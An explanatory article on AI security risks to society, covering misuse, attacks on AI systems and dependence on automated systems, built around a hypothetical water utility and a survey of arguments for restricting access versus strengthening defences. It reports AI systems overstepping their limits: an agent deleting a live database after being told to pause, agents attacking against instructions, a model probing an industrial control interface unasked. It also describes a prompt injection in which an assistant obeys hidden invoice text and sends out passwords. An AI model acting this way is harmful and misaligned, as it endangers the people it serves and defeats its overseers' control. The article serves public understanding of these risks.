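# Security risks to society from AI: misuse, attacks on models, and dependence on automated systems

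## What the security risks are and how they reach society

Artificial intelligence (AI) can weaken a society's security in three ways. People can use AI systems to attack others (misuse). Attackers can also turn an AI system against the organisation that runs it. And critical infrastructure, such as water, power, hospitals and payments, can come to depend on AI systems that then fail, by accident or through sabotage. Specialists in computer security, weapons and AI research began to study many of these dangers together in the late 2010s. AI systems have since gone from answering questions to operating other software for hours at a time.

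### The example of a water utility

A hypothetical water utility supplies a town of 40,000 people. It has a treatment works, a few dozen pumps and an office with ordinary computers. It also rents an AI assistant from an outside supplier. The assistant reads incoming email and works out the daily pumping schedule.

In an example of misuse, a criminal sets an AI program one night to look for a way into a utility's network. The program finds a server running out-of-date software, gets in through it and copies the customer records. By morning the criminal has locked the office computers and is demanding money.

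A month later, somebody with no access to the network sends the office an invoice containing an instruction for the assistant. The clerk never notices it, but the assistant follows it and sends a list of control-room passwords to an outside address. The sender didn't have to break in because the utility had already given the assistant the permissions it needed.

Then, during a hot week in August, the supplier's data centre goes down and no schedule arrives. The two operators who could work one out by hand have retired, and the reservoir runs low while their successors look for the old manuals.

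A remedy for one of these episodes may do little to prevent the others. Keeping powerful AI away from criminals would not have stopped the outage, and making an assistant ignore every planted sentence would not have prevented the town's water shortage in August.

A similar break-in took place in January 2026, when an unidentified attacker got into a municipal water and drainage utility in Monterrey, Mexico, during a wider campaign against Mexican government bodies, as the trade publication SecurityWeek reported. According to *AI in the Breach*, by Dragos, an industrial security company that helped investigate, researchers at another company, Gambit Security, recovered a large collection of material from the campaign, with substantial evidence that the attacker had used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models for core parts of the work. *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing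 OT Exposure Risk* (2026), a notice from WaterISAC, the water sector's body for sharing security information, reports that the AI identified an interface to the control system as a valuable target, although nobody had asked it to look for industrial equipment, and then tried likely passwords there without success. In May 2026 WaterISAC judged that such attacks were not yet autonomous or highly sophisticated, but that they already made common weaknesses easier and faster to exploit.

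### Models, agents and the machines they reach

Both the criminal's program and the utility's assistant are built on a language model, a program that takes a stretch of text and produces a continuation of it. Developers train the model on very large amounts of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers (its parameters, or weights) until its predictions improve, and then train it further to follow instructions. When the assistant handles an invoice, the supplier's instructions, the clerk's request and the invoice itself all reach the model as text. The second episode was possible because the model cannot reliably distinguish words that come from somebody entitled to give orders from words that don't.

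A model by itself only produces text. A programmer turns it into an agent by adding software that acts on that text. The software gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a browser, a command line or an email account. The model's output specifies a tool and how to use it. The software carries out that action, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again, sometimes for hundreds of rounds. An attacker's agent and a defender's agent can be the same product with different goals and permissions.

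Agents that break into computers mostly look for vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software that let somebody do what its makers did not intend. An exploit is a program or method that takes advantage of such a flaw, and a patch is an update that removes it. A flaw that the vendor does not yet know about is called a zero-day, and no patch exists for it. Once the vendor has disclosed and patched the flaw, it becomes an n-day, which attackers can still exploit on machines that have not been updated. The server in the example had an n-day because nobody had installed the patch, which is common in organisations with a small technical staff.

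The utility's operational technology sits behind the office network and consists of the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps, valves and switches. A wrong command to these machines can empty a reservoir or put too much chlorine in the water, rather than just spoil a file as it would on an office computer. Operators also tend to patch them late, because an update may mean stopping the plant. These risks are why it was so worrying that an AI model singled out the interface in Monterrey, which offered a possible path from stealing documents to controlling water equipment.

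### Who attacks, and what they want

A lone individual may act from a grudge, for money or out of curiosity, and has been limited mainly by skill. Criminal groups want money, so they need a victim who can pay and who believes that paying will restore the service. This gives them some reason to leave the plant repairable. They usually use ransomware, which locks files until the owner pays. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes underground marketplaces that now sell ready-made AI tools and AI-generated ransomware, which make such attacks possible for less skilled people.

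States may instead want secrets, or hidden access to a rival's infrastructure that they can save for a crisis, and occasionally they want to cause damage. They already employ skilled people, so AI probably gives them speed and volume more than know-how. Bengio and colleagues cite security analyses by AI developers in which state-linked groups used models to study disclosed vulnerabilities, write code for hacking tools and find ways to avoid detection.

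Whether stronger defenses deter an attacker depends partly on its aims. A criminal group will often move on when a target becomes harder to attack, but a state targeting one particular utility may not. The early stages of both kinds of attack look much alike, though, and nobody has publicly named the attacker in the Monterrey case.

### With an adversary and without one

Engineers separate security from reliability. A reliable system works consistently under the conditions its designers expected, while a secure system withstands people trying to interfere with it. The invoice was a security problem because someone wrote it to mislead the assistant. The August outage, if a cooling fault caused it, was a reliability problem. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) describes another reliability problem from July 2025, in which an AI agent on a coding platform,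 with no attacker involved, deleted a company's live database after the user had asked it to pause code changes.

Dependence involves both accidents and attacks, because the town runs short of water whether the data centre overheated or a hostile group shut it down. But the two risks have to be calculated differently. If the utility uses two AI suppliers, each out of service 1% of the time for unrelated reasons, both will be down together 0.01% of the time, or under an hour a year. If both rent computers from the same cloud company, and that company's faults cause all their outages, they will be down together for about 88 hours a year. This is called correlated failure, and here the second supplier does nothing to reduce the time without service. An attacker can make it worse by finding the shared component and disabling it in the hottest week of the year.

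A few companies supply the specialised chips, cloud services and ready-trained models behind generative AI, according to a 2025 review by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system (cited by Qiao and colleagues). If banks rely on these companies for core activities, one disruption could reach many banks at once.

### From an Oxford workshop to an official report

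*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) shaped the study of this subject. It grew out of a workshop at the University of Oxford in February 2017, which brought together experts on AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. The report loosely defines malicious use as practices "intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups, or a society", and groups the threats under digital, physical and political security.

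Their central argument is that AI reduces the skilled labour needed for a good attack. Attackers have always had to choose between many crude attacks and a few good ones. A generic fraudulent email costs almost nothing but rarely works, while a message based on research into one victim works far better but takes hours of skilled work. An AI system that does the research and writing is cheap to run and easy to copy, which eases this trade-off. More people can mount the better kind of attack, and more often, and targets that never justified an expert's time, such as a small-town water utility, become worth attacking.

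Brundage and colleagues expected new kinds of attack as well, some using abilities no person has and others exploiting flaws in AI systems. One flaw they listed was vulnerability to data poisoning, in which someone plants material in a model's training data to make the model misbehave. They also expected attacks to become more effective, more finely targeted and harder to trace. They left open whether attackers or defenders would gain more in the long run.

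The 2018 report *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* covers only cases in which somebody uses or compromises an AI system to undermine another's security. These include the criminal's break-in and the planted invoice. The report covers dependence on AI only where an attacker exploits it. For example, it warns that if one AI system directs many robots, a single attack could make all of them fail at once. It does not cover outages that nobody caused on purpose.

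The current official account of these risks is the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments requested at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the second edition, published in February 2026, and more than 100 experts contributed. Twenty-nine countries, including China but not the United States, nominated members of its advisory panel, as did the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations. The report summarises evidence and makes no policy recommendations.

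Bengio and colleagues divide the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. They give misuse its own chapter section. They cover attacks on AI systems in a box within the pages on cyberattacks, and warn that these attacks are especially serious when the system is used for sensitive work, such as an organisation's own cyber defences. They split dependence between malfunctions, which include unreliable systems, and systemic risks, which include people's excessive trust in those systems. This split may be one reason dependence gets less attention than hackers do.

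The evidence for these risks is uneven. It is considered robust for AI-generated media and software vulnerabilities, but for risks tied to future capabilities it comes from laboratory studies, modelling and theory. For example, several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that new models would help novices develop biological weapons.

The evidence also stops before December 2025, and parts of it are out of date. The authors knew of no fully autonomous cyberattack in the real world, but by September 2026 their chair, Bengio, was describing AI agents that had launched coordinated attacks on their own, against instructions (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). Bengio also co-chairs a newer UN body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its *Preliminary Report*, published in July 2026, warns above all that safeguards cannot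 keep pace with AI's growing capabilities.

By November 2026, at least one international survey had a separate heading for dependence. Qiao and colleagues, writing for the World Internet Conference, list "Critical System Risks" beside misuse, and include instability from errors, breakdowns and malicious attacks under that heading. They also give counts from an OECD monitor that gathers press reports of AI incidents and hazards. It has about 2,700 records for 2024, about 4,600 for 2025, and more than that for the first eight months of 2026. They warn that media coverage and collection methods affect these totals, so the rise in records does not measure the rise in harm.

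### Marginal risk

Even a perfect count of incidents involving AI would not show how many would have happened without it. Marginal risk is the risk with an AI system minus the risk without it.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a stoppage costs the water utility $4 million, and that attackers without AI would cause one in 2% of years. The expected loss is 0.02 × $4 million, or $80,000 a year. If AI tools raise the chance to 3%, the expected loss rises to $120,000, so the marginal risk from AI is $40,000 a year. If every attacker now uses AI, every attack will appear in the records as an AI incident, although two thirds of the expected loss would exist even without AI.

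The answer depends heavily on what "without" means. Suppose a developer releases a new model and the chance rises from 3% to 3.2%. The release adds $8,000 a year compared with the AI tools already on the market, while the total is $48,000 compared with a world with no AI. Bengio and colleagues define marginal risk by the narrower comparison, with existing models and other technologies as the baseline. That is fair to the developer, who did not create the earlier tools. But ten such releases would add $80,000, even though the reviewers of each one would have counted only $8,000. Marginal risk can also be negative. If the utility uses the new model to find and fix its own flaws, and the chance falls from 3% to 2.5%, the marginal risk is minus $20,000.

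AI's real effect on attacks is much harder to measure, because nobody can observe what would have happened without AI. Bengio and colleagues cite an 87% rise in ransomware attacks on industrial organisations in one year. They group that figure under data and credential theft, but judge that AI's part in the growth of these threats is limited and probably secondary to other causes. Better detection can also make attacks seem more frequent.

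### How 272 experts rate the risks

The average loss can be the same for a hundred small stoppages as for one enormous one, and much of the worry about AI concerns the enormous one. There is little history to go on, so researchers have asked experts. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran a Delphi study, in which panel members answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. They recruited 272 people from 37 countries and held three rounds between September and November 2025; 214 people completed all three. For each of 24 risks, experts who knew the area divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

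The average estimated chance of catastrophe from "weapons & cyberattacks", the category closest to misuse in the water example, was 21.0% (95% confidence interval 15.1% to 27.5%) if governments and companies carried on as before, and 12% with "pragmatic" countermeasures. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, 26.8% picked this category, more than picked any other. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use, a category closer to the August outage, ranked eighth among the concerns but only twentieth in severity. The experts seem to have expected it to cause frequent trouble but few disasters, though the paper suggests other possible reasons for the gap, such as the prominence of risks outside a person's own field.

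The 21% covers malware, autonomous weapons and biological, chemical and nuclear weapons together, so it is not an estimate for cyberattacks alone. It also doesn't measure how much risk AI adds, since neither scenario removed AI. A loss of $100 billion is a far lower threshold than a million deaths, and experts may have had different harms in mind. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a survey may worry more than their peers, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than experienced forecasters do. Forecasting tournaments produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but for much larger catastrophes, with a threshold of 800 million deaths in one case.

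The comparison between risks and the panel's view of who is most exposed and who is most responsible are probably more reliable than any single percentage. The panel rated AI users and the general public as most exposed, and gave most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. The water utility has to keep the water running even though it neither built the technology nor writes the rules.

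## The case for restricting access to powerful models

Governments restrict who can obtain enriched uranium, the ingredients of nerve agents and certain pathogens. Several prominent AI researchers and executives want comparable limits on the most capable AI models, because they expect those models to put the means of mass harm into too many hands. They put the argument in different ways, but it comes down to five claims:

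1. Some people want to do enormous harm, and the threat of punishment will not deter all of them.
2. Until now, most of them have lacked the skill.
3. Advanced AI can supply the skill.
4. Society cannot raise its defences everywhere before somebody uses it.
5. Companies and governments can limit access to the most capable models at a tolerable cost.

Anyone who accepts all five has reason to limit access at the companies that train the models and the factories that make their chips.

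### Bostrom's urn

The idea that an invention could be too dangerous for everyone to have is older than today's AI models. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care.

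Bostrom's main example, which he calls "easy nukes", changes one fact of history. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. Szilard would want to keep this secret, but to persuade other physicists to stop publishing he would have to tell them why. A government could close the physics departments, but some of the expelled students would then work out the reason. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but it could never collect them all. Before long, extortionists or people who just wanted to see what would happen would be destroying cities.

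The vulnerable world hypothesis, which generalises from it, is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot watch people closely enough to stop every small group, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People also have a wide range of motives, and a few (the "apocalyptic residual") would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

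A weapon that is difficult to make can still threaten civilisation if a single attack does enough damage. Bostrom imagines a team of five semi-skilled people working for a year. Most cities would probably survive if such a team could produce one small, bulky nuclear device, but civilisation would probably last only a few more years if it could produce a pathogen that kills billions from a single release. His paper is about technology in general, but an AI model could create this danger without inventing a new weapon, by enabling such a team to do work that would otherwise require a national laboratory.

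### Motive without skill

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, argues that the motive for mass killing and the ability to do it seldom occur in the same person. Somebody able to make and release a plague probably has a doctorate, a disciplined temperament, a promising career and a lot to lose, while the disturbed loner who wants to kill strangers usually has none of these.

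Exceptions include the mathematician Theodore Kaczynski, who posted bombs and evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years, and the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Neither used a contagious agent, and Amodei attributes this to a lack of ability, even among people this capable. He worries that a powerful model could guide an average person through making one over weeks or months, helping when steps go wrong, much as technical support helps a customer fix a computer. Many of the facts are freely available online, but this does not reassure him, because looking them up was never the only difficulty.

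These cases suggest that skilled mass killers are rare, but they are weak evidence of how many unskilled people would have tried with an expert tutor, and nobody has a good estimate of that number. Amodei thinks the best objection to his view is that even people who want to kill may not want to use a contagious weapon. It may infect the person who releases it, it is hard to aim, and it takes months of patient work, which may not appeal to somebody in a rage. He thinks an attack probably would not come as soon as one became widely possible. But he points out that terrorist groups do plan patiently, as the September 11 hijackers did, and that a single attack by any one of millions of people over several years would be enough to cause the harm he fears.

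Society could instead try to change people's motives, but Bostrom estimates that even halving the undeterrable group would reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%. He finds it plausible that the group includes more than one person in a million, which would be at least 8,000 people worldwide. Nobody knows how many of them would have to act before civilisation collapsed. To illustrate his reasoning, suppose the number needed is between one and a million, with each tenfold step equally likely. The chance that 8,000 are enough is then log₁₀(8,000) ÷ 6, or 65%. Halving the group to 4,000 lowers that chance only to 60%.

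The same calculation is a problem for access limits, though. A rule that kept powerful models away from half of these people would also lower the chance only to 60%. To lower it to 15%, the rule would have to keep out all but eight of the 8,000.

### Why defences might come too late

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that, for pathogens and critical infrastructure, defenders cannot make wide access safe by using the same models to protect everybody first. They point out that a pathogen copies itself, while people have to develop, manufacture and distribute a treatment.

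Infrastructure suffers from patch lag, a delay in fixing software flaws. A web browser gets frequent updates and can be fairly resilient, but a water works may run the same flawed software for years or decades. An update can mean stopping the plant, the software's maker may have gone out of business, or other equipment may only work with the old version. An AI model that finds every flaw in a pump controller does not solve any of these problems, and an attacker needs only one flaw that the operator has missed.

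Amodei agrees about biology but is more hopeful about cybersecurity. He supports air disinfection, faster vaccine development and better protective equipment, but expects limited help from them because outbreaks usually spread faster than people can organise a response. He would also require DNA synthesis companies to screen their orders. In an MIT study he cites, 36 of 38 such companies fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. He thinks cyberattacks are much less likely than biological attacks to kill people on a large scale, and he sees at least some hope that well-funded defenders could keep up. The argument for restriction is therefore strongest for biological weapons, and a limit that makes sense there may not make sense for a model whose main dangerous capability is finding software flaws.

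### The comparison with nuclear material

Controls on nuclear weapons have worked better on materials than on ideas. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the Second World War, and Bostrom says it would have needed only another year or two without its spies in the American project. But plutonium and enriched uranium were so hard to make that when he was writing, more than 70 years after Hiroshima, only nine states had nuclear weapons, and as far as anyone knew no group outside government had ever had one.

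Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep advanced AI chips from terrorists and small hostile states. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of these specialised chips, and few companies can manufacture them. Sellers would need a licence that records each chip's recipient, owners would report every resale or move, and inspectors would check the chips' locations against the records. The chips could also estimate which country they are in by timing signals from known landmarks, and switch themselves off if they are in the wrong one. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that even rivals such as the United States and China would cooperate, as the Cold War powers did over nuclear material.

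The comparison with uranium fails in some important ways, several of which its supporters admit. Chip controls would reduce smuggling without ending it. Hendrycks and colleagues also consider it implausible that companies could protect a model's weights against the most capable states, since doing so could take years and drive away the foreign researchers the companies depend on. Their proposal aims only to keep out well-funded terrorists and employees who might leak the weights on principle. Most importantly, weights, unlike uranium, are information that anyone can copy once it is published, and running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one. On this point, Hendrycks and colleagues compare weights to a bioweapons "cookbook" instead.

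Bostrom is even more doubtful about restricting access. He writes that it works against some threats, but not once the ingredients are widely available. His general remedy is much stronger policing and global government. Under the policing he imagines, everyone would wear a camera and microphone around the neck, and AI software would watch the feeds for signs of an attack. At $140 a person per year, this would cost less than 1% of world output. He acknowledges that such a system could entrench a tyranny, and does not say whether the world should build it. He also suggests milder measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA for customers so that people don't buy their own machines. An AI company that keeps its model on its own servers and sells access to it already works in much the same way, and this is far less intrusive than compulsory cameras.

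### How far the limits should go

People who accept the argument still disagree about what to restrict. In January 2026 Amodei wanted governments to start with transparency rules, and thought binding rules on biological risks might be justified soon. Later that year, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had shown how much the strongest models could do against computer systems, he called in *Policy on the AI Exponential* for mandatory outside testing of every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. A government could then block or reverse a release. That power would also let it stage a release, for instance by giving hospitals and software makers access before the public.

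Amodei compares this to the way regulators certify aircraft. He writes that future models may be more like "weaponizable nuclear materials" and need stricter rules, but he does not want to write those rules yet. He has a commercial interest here, since strict rules could hurt rivals that give away their model weights, but the rules would also bind his own company, Anthropic. Anthropic already runs filters to block help with biological weapons, which in some models account for close to 5% of the cost of answering users. Amodei fears that competitors will skip such filters to save money unless the law requires them.

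Hendrycks and colleagues put more weight on who the user is. After checking a virologist's employer and purpose, the company could give her help that it would deny to an anonymous account, and it could cut off anyone who abused that access. They don't expect any single barrier to be enough. If filters, identity checks and monitoring each stopped 90% of dangerous attempts and failed independently, one attempt in a thousand would get through, which is the thousandfold reduction in the example of the 8,000. But a person with a copy of the weights can run the model without any of these barriers, so Hendrycks and colleagues want an international ban on releasing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist. They accept that releasing less dangerous models has clear benefits.

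Others would slow the development of the models themselves. In March 2023, Yoshua Bengio signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. If safeguards cannot keep pace with capabilities, as his UN panel has since warned, filters and account checks will protect less with each new model, which strengthens the case for building such models more slowly. Bengio also worries about more than misuse, because checks on users would not stop the self-directed agents he described to the Security Council.

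In June 2026 Anthropic also discussed pausing frontier development so that society and safety research could catch up, Quartz (2026) reported, and Anthropic's Jack Clark said on CNN that he had a gas pedal but no brake pedal. By September the company had briefly paused some training and testing, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Because the pause was a response to the behaviour of Anthropic's own agents, it shows that a company can stop for a while, but not that stopping keeps a model from criminals. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a general moratorium, arguing that armed forces want the abilities that would trigger the pause and that no state could verify that its rivals had stopped.

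### The claim that carries the most weight

The case for restricting access depends most on the claim that society cannot raise its defences in time, because someone can agree that dangerous people exist and that AI makes them more capable, and still want everybody to have the best models. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves hold that a technology that helps defenders more than attackers should spread widely. A study finding that today's models give novices little practical help would weaken the case for restricting those models, but next year's models would need a new study.

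Hendrycks and colleagues describe non-proliferation as a way to give governments time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. That makes sense only if defences will eventually arrive. Otherwise, temporary limits would merely postpone the disaster, and the world would be left with something like the camera surveillance Bostrom describes.

The claim would be wrong if even the slowest defenders, using the same models as the attackers, could act first. In software, small utilities and hospitals would have to install patches before attackers could exploit the flaws. In biology, health services would have to contain a deliberate outbreak, started in several cities at once, while there were still few cases.

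## The case for strengthening defences instead

Other researchers want governments to focus mainly on protecting likely targets, and much less on deciding who may have a powerful model. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the best-known version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity, and expect it to change the economy slowly because companies need time to reorganise around it. Their argument about misuse is separate, because criminals can use AI in an attack without going through that reorganisation.

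People who favour strengthening defences argue that a model cannot distinguish harmful requests from innocent ones without information about how its answers will be used. An attacker must also get past obstacles outside the model, and the people who maintain those obstacles can use AI too. Supporters of this approach also think confining powerful models to a few companies creates other dangers.

### The phishing example

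Phishing means tricking someone into giving away a password or opening a harmful file. In Narayanan and Kapoor's example, an attacker's program searches social media for employees of a large company who have posted personal details. It picks a few, has a model write each one a friendly email, and uses the passwords it collects to log in. None of the model's tasks is malicious in itself, and a marketing department might ask for a similar email. The harm comes from how the attacker's program combines the steps, and the model has no access to that program.

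A developer could give the model more information, such as the user's private data, to help it judge intent. Narayanan and Kapoor think this would weaken security. It would break the rule of least privilege, under which each program gets only the access its job requires, and it would create another store of personal data for thieves to steal. They still want developers to train models to refuse, which deters casual wrongdoers, but they don't expect this to stop determined ones.

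The defences to strengthen are mail filters, browsers that block malicious websites, operating systems that prevent unauthorised access, and staff training. Security specialists developed these over decades to stop human attackers. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attacker sends 10,000 phishing emails. The filter lets 5% through, 10% of the people who receive one give away a password, and a second login check stops 90% of the resulting break-ins. The attacker gets into five accounts. If AI makes the emails convincing enough to fool twice as many recipients, the number rises to ten, and a filter that lets through only 2.5% brings it back to five. The defenders don't need to know which model wrote the emails. But AI also makes emails cheaper to produce, and if the attacker sends ten times as many, the filter can let through only one in 400 to keep the number at five.

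Phishing is a favourable example for this view because a request for a persuasive email is so ambiguous. A request for help making a particular virus more contagious is much less ambiguous, although some vaccine researchers might have a good reason to ask.

### Stopping harm after the model has spread

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, divide the path from a model to the damage it causes into five stages. Somebody develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Limits on models act on the first two stages. Adaptation, as they define it, reduces the expected damage without changing which capabilities exist or who has them.

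They sort adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy. In their example, a criminal uses AI-written emails to get into an arms manufacturer's computers and sells the designs to a foreign state. The manufacturer can make the attempt harder by hiding its employees' contact details (avoidance). It can make the attempt less likely to succeed by warning staff about suspicious emails and letting very few of them open the most sensitive files (defence). It can also keep some false documents on its servers, so that the buyer cannot trust the stolen designs (remedy). For infrastructure, their remedies include backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting the electricity grid. Similarly, a town will keep its water supply when its AI supplier fails if operators can still schedule the pumps by hand.

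Societies have to keep choosing among these measures, a process Bernardi and colleagues describe as a three-step cycle. A society first assesses a risk by tracing how an AI system could lead to harm. It then identifies possible responses and compares their drawbacks, including the burden on legitimate users. Finally, it puts some of them into practice, measures the results and starts again. Bernardi and colleagues use "resilience" to mean the capacity to keep repeating this cycle.

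Supporters of adaptation expect it to matter more as training gets cheaper. The computing used to train GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than was used for GPT-3. A rule that applies above a fixed level of capability therefore has to cover more developers every year, and might one day have to cover individuals.

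But Bernardi and colleagues call adaptation a complement to limits on models, and they recommend that companies release new models in stages to give everyone else time to prepare. Their paper is a good argument for spending more on defences, but it doesn't support dropping the limits.

### How much an open model adds

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot take them back or watch what people do with them. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, asked how much risk such open-weight models add to what exists already, and proposed six steps for finding out:

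1. Name the threat, including who would attack and how.
2. Establish how much of this harm happens without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Work out how easily defenders could respond.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They compared seven earlier studies of misuse with this list and found the analysis incomplete in six. Those six studies could not show by themselves that open models had made society less safe, though this doesn't mean they were wrong.

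Kapoor and colleagues then worked through two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for the automated search for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools, defenders could use the new ones, and nobody had shown that criminals were succeeding with open models. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because an amateur could use an open model adapted to produce images of one particular person, and many image models ran on an ordinary laptop or phone. Even so, they thought it was too late to restrict image models in general, and recommended action against the specially adapted models and the spread of the pictures. A high marginal risk is therefore not enough to justify restricting a model, because the restriction also has to be feasible.

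The finding on software flaws dates from February 2024, and the models have changed a great deal since. It also depends on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that stronger models would not greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders. One way to give defenders better access is to give them new models before the public, which itself limits access. The framework also leaves out the benefits of releasing a model and any unforeseen risks.

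### Tools that both sides can use

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026), the journalist Derek Thompson accepted much of what Narayanan and Kapoor had written about jobs, but thought AI's dangers were abnormal enough to justify extraordinary regulation. They replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) that computer security had already withstood a similar shock.

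Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is the fuzzer, a program that feeds software huge numbers of odd inputs to see what makes it fail. For years, fuzzers have found flaws on a scale no person could match, and anybody can download one. Defenders gained a lot from fuzzers, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems than outsiders do. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore worry about models that refuse to look for flaws, because a hospital's security staff would lose the help while a determined adversary could train its own model.

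Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such changes can be painful. When worms (programs that copy themselves from machine to machine) first spread across the internet, attackers had the advantage for a while, and teenagers could take down major shopping sites. This time, they expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk, and they want AI-assisted security testing for all of them. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's scheme, gives selected defenders access to its Mythos model, which they consider important but insufficient.

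They take a similar approach to biological weapons. Because an attacker with a good model still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, they want to tighten the screening of DNA orders, track dangerous materials, and ask trusted experts to look for gaps. These steps would also help against an attacker without AI. But nearly all the DNA companies in the study Amodei cites filled a dangerous order, so screening is still weak.

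### The risks of central control

If thousands of organisations rely on the same model, an attacker who finds a weakness in it can exploit it against all of them, much as worms in the 2000s spread through the many computers running Microsoft Windows. A country that has relied on keeping models scarce is also poorly protected if somebody leaks a model's weights or finds a much cheaper way to train one. Narayanan and Kapoor expect governments to respond to each such failure by demanding more power, until officials decide which AI research people may publish.

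They compare this with the US government's attempt to control encryption software, which included export limits and a criminal investigation of a programmer. The government later dropped most of these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. The comparison is only partly fair, because encryption mainly protects the people who use it, while a model that finds security flaws is as useful for breaking into systems as for protecting them.

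Limits on access also leave some defenders out. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Mythos was too dangerous for public release, and *The Making of a Mythos*, from the Indian defence research institute IDSA, warns of the resulting unequal access. The institute advises India to update or replace the old systems in its critical infrastructure, which Narayanan and Kapoor would also recommend.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, wants inventors to speed up technologies that do more to protect people than to harm them, and to choose ones that don't put a central authority in charge. He introduced this programme in *My techno-optimism* (2023) and developed it in *d/acc* (2025), a name that stands for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. He thinks central authorities are often a source of danger themselves. He writes that governments funded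 risky virus research that may have caused the Covid pandemic, and that safety laws usually exempt the armed forces, which he considers the most likely to cause an AI catastrophe.

Buterin illustrates the programme with an imagined outbreak in 2042, in a world where sewage monitoring has caught earlier outbreaks, most buildings filter their air, and people carry pocket devices that detect the new virus. The outbreak dies out after about 60% of people follow advice to wear a mask or stay at home. Suppose each case would otherwise cause three more, that clean air halves this, and that the 60% infect nobody. Each case then causes 3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 new ones, so the outbreak shrinks. This would also work against a deliberate release if the equipment was already in place, but supporters of restriction worry mostly about the years before it is.

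Buterin, unlike Narayanan and Kapoor, considers AI fundamentally different from other technologies. *AI is not normal technology*, a critique of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, suggests that their policies may even be right because AI is *not* normal, which would make it especially dangerous to slow down one's own defences while adversaries advance. A reader can therefore reject the comparison with electricity and still accept much of the policy.

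### When there is no time to adapt

The most serious objection, which also underlies the case for restriction, is that some harms will arrive before the defences do. Patches reach old equipment slowly, and Ellis (2026), in *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees*, adds that an attacker with an AI system can attack tens of thousands of targets without waiting for a committee's approval or next year's budget. Bernardi and colleagues concede that AI may create problems faster than institutions can respond, and that some of the damage could be permanent. Societies took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

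Buterin found a version of this objection the most compelling criticism of his first essay. His critics argued that if AI will surpass people within a few years, speeding up good technologies isn't enough, and governments must also slow down the bad ones. His first answer is legal liability for users who cause harm with AI, for the companies that build or supply it, and possibly for the owners of any equipment that an AI hacks. Liability would give those owners a strong reason to secure their equipment. But a small water utility that can't afford new controllers probably couldn't afford to pay damages either.

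If that proved too weak, Buterin would want the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies approved them every week. The mechanism resembles the chip controls that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, but Buterin's version would stop everyone at once instead of letting some continue. He accepts such a large restriction because he agrees that there might not be enough time to adapt.

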